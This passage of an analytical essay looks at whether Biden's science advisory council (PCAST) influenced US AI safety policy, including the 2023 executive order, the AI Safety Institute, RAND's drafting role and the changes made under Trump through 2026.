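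One likely reason for this omission is that the council saw AI as an assistant with serious limits. It judged the tools of 2024 "still quite weak at demonstrating true creativity, analysis, or high-level strategic thinking". It also considered generative AI far too unreliable to run continuously without human oversight, particularly in science. It expected people to keep directing research and automated laboratories to need expert supervision for decades.

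Two years later, Tao, one of the working group's leaders, described more capable tools in a paper with Klowden, *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026). They wrote that the leading models could solve increasingly complicated mathematical problems, with proofs that others could check, and that people would have to reconsider what creativity is. They also found that the same models could make basic mistakes, such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime, which supports the council's advice to verify AI's output.

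### Whether responsible use counts as safety policy

A defender of the council's influence could reply, with some justification, that rules for using AI in research are a kind of safety policy. The government's framework on synthetic DNA was enforced through conditions on research grants, and the council's plans for responsible use of AI would have worked through grants too.

But the plans would not have covered the people behind most of the risks in the order. A company that trained a very large model with its own money would not have had to submit one. The companies that signed the commitments and had to report under the order were mainly developers of powerful models, whereas the council was writing about scientists who use them. Most of the risks in the proposed plans are also ways research can go wrong, such as biased or irreproducible results. "Potential harmful applications" is on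 the list, but the council did not say which applications it meant or what an agency should do if it found one.

The wording is also soft. Agencies should "consider" requiring the plans, and NIST should "continue" to support work on benchmarks for qualities such as a model's accuracy and fairness. The council added nothing to the work on harmful capabilities that the order had already assigned to NIST.

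The reply works better for NAIRR. Independent researchers can't look for dangerous flaws in large models without access to them. The council made this argument itself, writing that the public had a crucial interest in a wide range of studies of AI systems' weaknesses and of how well different remedies work. Horvitz told the April meeting that the pilot's first call for proposals had focused on fairness, bias, safety and reliability. A fully funded NAIRR could therefore have supported a good deal of safety research outside the companies. But the idea came from others. A national commission on AI and security had promoted it in 2021, the task force had drawn up the plan by January 2023, and the order had set up the pilot before the council began its report.

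## Evidence on influence from dates, drafting and later events

### What the dates exclude

The public could send ideas to the working group until 1 August 2023. The White House had announced the first voluntary commitments eleven days earlier, so the group could not have reviewed all the ideas before seven companies signed. Eight more companies signed in September. The main change in their version of the text was to which models it covered, which was unrelated to the group's questions about disinformation.

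The dates also rule out the council's report as a cause of any of the three measures. It came out six months after the order and the announcement of the AI Safety Institute. The order influenced the report by requesting it and setting its subject.

Members could still have influenced the order through private advice. They met Biden 15 weeks before the first commitments and again on 27 September. According to an Associated Press account in Fortune (2023), Biden and his aides finalized the order on the Thursday before he signed it, in a meeting scheduled for 30 minutes that lasted 70. That left four weeks for a good argument made in September to affect the text, which is long enough to change a definition or a deadline but probably too short to start a new section that many agencies had to agree on. The drafters could also have used ideas from the public submissions, because the order came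 13 weeks after the submission deadline.

Biden was already interested in AI by then. *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (Levy, 2024) describes Prabhakar taking a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show the president what was coming, and presents this as the first step toward the order. This was before the council's April meeting and two months before the working group existed. Prabhakar was probably acting as science adviser, not as the council's co-chair.

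### The five questions and the order

The order's section on synthetic content has the most in common with the working group's project. Two of the group's five questions have a clear match there:

| Working group's question | Closest match in the order's section |
|---|---|
| How can people find trustworthy information and confirm where media came from? | A report and guidance on authentication and provenance; labels for the government's own content |
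| How should society deal with malicious actors who manipulate beliefs? | None |
| What could detect and counter AI-generated disinformation? | A report and guidance on detecting synthetic content and testing the software for it |
| How can the public's contact with elected representatives survive AI-generated noise? | None |
| How can everyone learn to spot AI fakes? | None |

The White House also told the Commerce Department to look at ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. The group's launch notice does not mention either problem.

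The match on provenance is weaker evidence of influence because the idea was not new. Seven companies had promised watermarks or provenance systems in July, before the group's deadline. PCAST wrote in the launch notice that the group wanted to build on existing federal work and look for what was missing.

The Associated Press account gives a different origin for the labelling rules. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said the president had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of audio. According to the account, the possibility of such fakes led Biden to make labelling and watermarking a priority. He also wanted to protect older Americans from scam calls in which a caller sounds like a relative, whereas the working group was asking mainly about democracy and public debate. The account does not identify who showed Biden the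 fakes. If a council member did so at the April meeting, the case for influence would be much stronger.

The section's list of officials is another reason to doubt the council's influence. Commerce had to send its report to the budget director and the national security adviser, and the budget office then had to consult several cabinet departments before telling agencies how to label their content. The section names neither the council nor Prabhakar's office, OSTP. If the section had grown out of the council's project, OSTP would have been an obvious office to include, and the order did include it in the provisions on synthetic DNA. The overlap seems more likely to reflect a worry that many people in Washington shared in the summer of 2023.

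### Who negotiated and drafted the measures

Most accounts credit White House staff, above all Reed. Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* credits him with leading the government-wide effort behind both the voluntary commitments and the order. The organization was announcing his hiring, so it had a reason to be generous. But its description is consistent with the order, which put the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's post, in joint charge of preparing the national security memorandum on AI.

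Reed in turn called Elizabeth Kelly, who later ran the AI Safety Institute, a "driving force" behind the order (The Washington Times, 2024).

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser for AI, spoke publicly for the order. In Popular Science's *Here’s what to know about President Biden’s sweeping AI executive order*, he compared AI policy to a decathlon, in which the government could not choose its events. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, then a senior White House official, had recruited Buchanan from Georgetown University and assigned him to help write AI policy. Buchanan told the Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He was responding to questions about the university centre's donors, so his answer doesn't show where he got his ideas, but it makes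 it unlikely that he took instructions from PCAST, which had consulted him as an expert.

Levy's article supports the case for Prabhakar's influence, but a demonstration in March is only limited evidence of influence on a legal text issued in October. Section 4 assigned most of its work to the Commerce Department, but none of these accounts credits the department's staff with drafting the order.

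The Associated Press account is the only one of the drafting that mentions the council. It lists two council meetings on AI, alongside two cabinet meetings, among the months of discussions that led up to the drafting. This is evidence that the council helped Biden learn about AI, but the scientists' remarks to him that the account reports were about AI's benefits. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist talked about how AI could explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed how it could model extreme weather. Both subjects appear in the council's summary of its September meeting, and the physicist was very likely Saul Perlmutter, a Nobel laureate who attended. The account therefore fits the view that the council worked mainly on AI for science.

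The White House also took advice from people with no official role. Good Morning America reports that Barack Obama spoke to AI companies, advocacy groups and academics to inform the administration's approach, and discussed AI with Biden over lunch in June 2023.

### RAND and other outside advisers

The best-documented outside contribution to the order came from RAND, a nonprofit research organization that Matheny had left the White House to run. Most of the detail comes from a hostile letter to Matheny by Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz accused RAND of having "an outsized role" in drafting the order and linked this to what he called a campaign of censorship.

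More useful than Cruz's rhetoric is the Politico reporting he cites, which said that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND had helped. A RAND spokesperson later said only that the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, which still means that RAND advised on the order's text.

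In September 2023, RAND testimony to a Senate subcommittee proposed six federal actions, starting with a requirement for large computing clusters that could train powerful AI. Six weeks later, the order made owners of very large clusters report them. Cruz argues that all six proposals ended up in the order. The similarity alone would prove little about RAND's influence, for the same reason that the overlap on deepfakes proves little about the council's, and the drafting was well under way by September. But RAND also acknowledges that it advised on the order, whereas the council claimed no such role in its farewell letter to Biden.

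Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 specifically to advise on AI, and the committee published its first annual report in May 2023. It had therefore given the president formal advice on AI months before the order, which the council had not done. Yet the Associated Press's and Levy's accounts of the drafting don't credit this committee either. Journalists may find advisory committees dull, so the council's absence from most of these stories is weaker evidence against its influence than it first appears.

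There is no known evidence that the council helped found the AI Safety Institute, whose first director came from Reed's circle of White House staff.

### What became of the council's advice

The council's main request was that Congress fully fund NAIRR, the shared computing program for researchers. Soon after the report came out, OSTP, the National Science Foundation and the council held an event to mark its release and the NAIRR pilot's first 35 awards of computing time. The White House credited the pilot to the order and to the earlier task force's recommendations. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI took part, and the group thanked industry for contributing resources. The event shows that the council was promoting NAIRR, but its report came too late to have caused those awards.

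Giving researchers more computing power remained a policy aim under President Trump. A House Science Committee (2026) hearing paper lists it among the points on which an earlier House report agreed with Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. But it is unclear whether Congress has provided anything near the full funding that the council asked for.

Even less is clear about the plans for responsible use. According to PCAST's minutes, Greene said in April 2024 that funding agencies should require the plans, which was a firmer position than the written report's. The plans would follow the principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's Risk Management Framework. The agencies then had nine months before Biden left office, and it is uncertain whether any acted. After that, a requirement based partly on Biden's Blueprint had poor prospects.

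So there is little sign that the council changed policy even on its own subject. This only slightly weakens the case that it influenced safety policy, because Congress controlled NAIRR's funding and a change of president cut short the time for everything else.

### The safety measures after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office and signed a replacement three days later. The replacement told officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the replacement more broadly, as telling officials to terminate all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. The revocation did not cancel the voluntary commitments, which the companies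 had made separately.

The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Daily Signal quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although he also said the centre would evaluate commercial AI systems and keep them secure.

The administration then moved back towards testing. According to EY, it announced on 5 May 2026 that several leading developers had agreed to give CAISI access to new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, like the ones the institute had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that officials now justified the tests by citing immediate threats to national security, with less attention to ethics or existential danger. Fortune also reports that the change followed an uproar over Anthropic's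 Mythos model.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) describes it as a cybersecurity measure on its face, with instructions to protect federal systems, evaluate models' cyber capabilities and share information about software vulnerabilities. The order also formalized voluntary review before release. Scientific American (2026) called it a major shift and noted that Trump had recently backed away from an earlier draft.

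Biden's order never required a licence, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that month, in effect a licensing system that could extend to other companies.

By November the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

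Government testing of advanced models has therefore outlasted the order that started it. According to the reporting, testing returned in 2026 because of alarm over Mythos. The officials described in the reporting are at Commerce and in the White House, and it contains no evidence that the council's work in 2023 and 2024 had a lasting effect on safety policy.

### The council under Trump

Trump's council is very different from Biden's, most of whose members had held university posts. In *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, counts one scientist among Trump's first appointees and describes the membership as dominated by billionaires, large technology companies and the cryptocurrency industry.

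The new council's co-chairs are the investor David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP. Both held White House posts that the January 2025 order made responsible for reviewing Biden's AI measures and writing the AI Action Plan. According to the Revolving Door Project, Kratsios also has a central part in the Genesis Mission, a program with the Department of Energy to speed up scientific discovery. The program's subject is close to that of the 2024 report, but it was launched in November 2025, before Trump announced the council's first members in 2026. Sacks has since left his post as White House AI czar, according to the Brennan Center.

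The two men's known influence on AI policy thus came through their government jobs, not through the council.

### Records that could settle the question

Several kinds of unpublished record would be better evidence than anything now in public:

- notes and slides from the council's private discussions with Biden in April and September 2023, and from its closed session in May
- drafts or memos that the working group wrote about deepfakes, and any summary of the public's submissions
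- messages about AI policy between council members or staff and Reed, Buchanan, Kelly or OSTP
- successive drafts of section 4 of the order, with comments from the people who reviewed them

A working group memo containing wording that later appeared in the order would nearly prove influence. If a full set of drafts and comments showed no sign of the council's involvement, that would be strong evidence against it.

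Some of this may already be available. OSTP is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which the Washington Examiner used to get its documents on Buchanan's hiring. But agencies can withhold internal deliberations, and the White House's own files come under the Presidential Records Act. Under that act, the public can request Biden's records from 20 January 2030, five years after he left office. A departing president can also close certain categories of records, including confidential advice from his advisers, for up to 12 years. If Biden did so, the notes of what the council told him could stay closed until January 2037.
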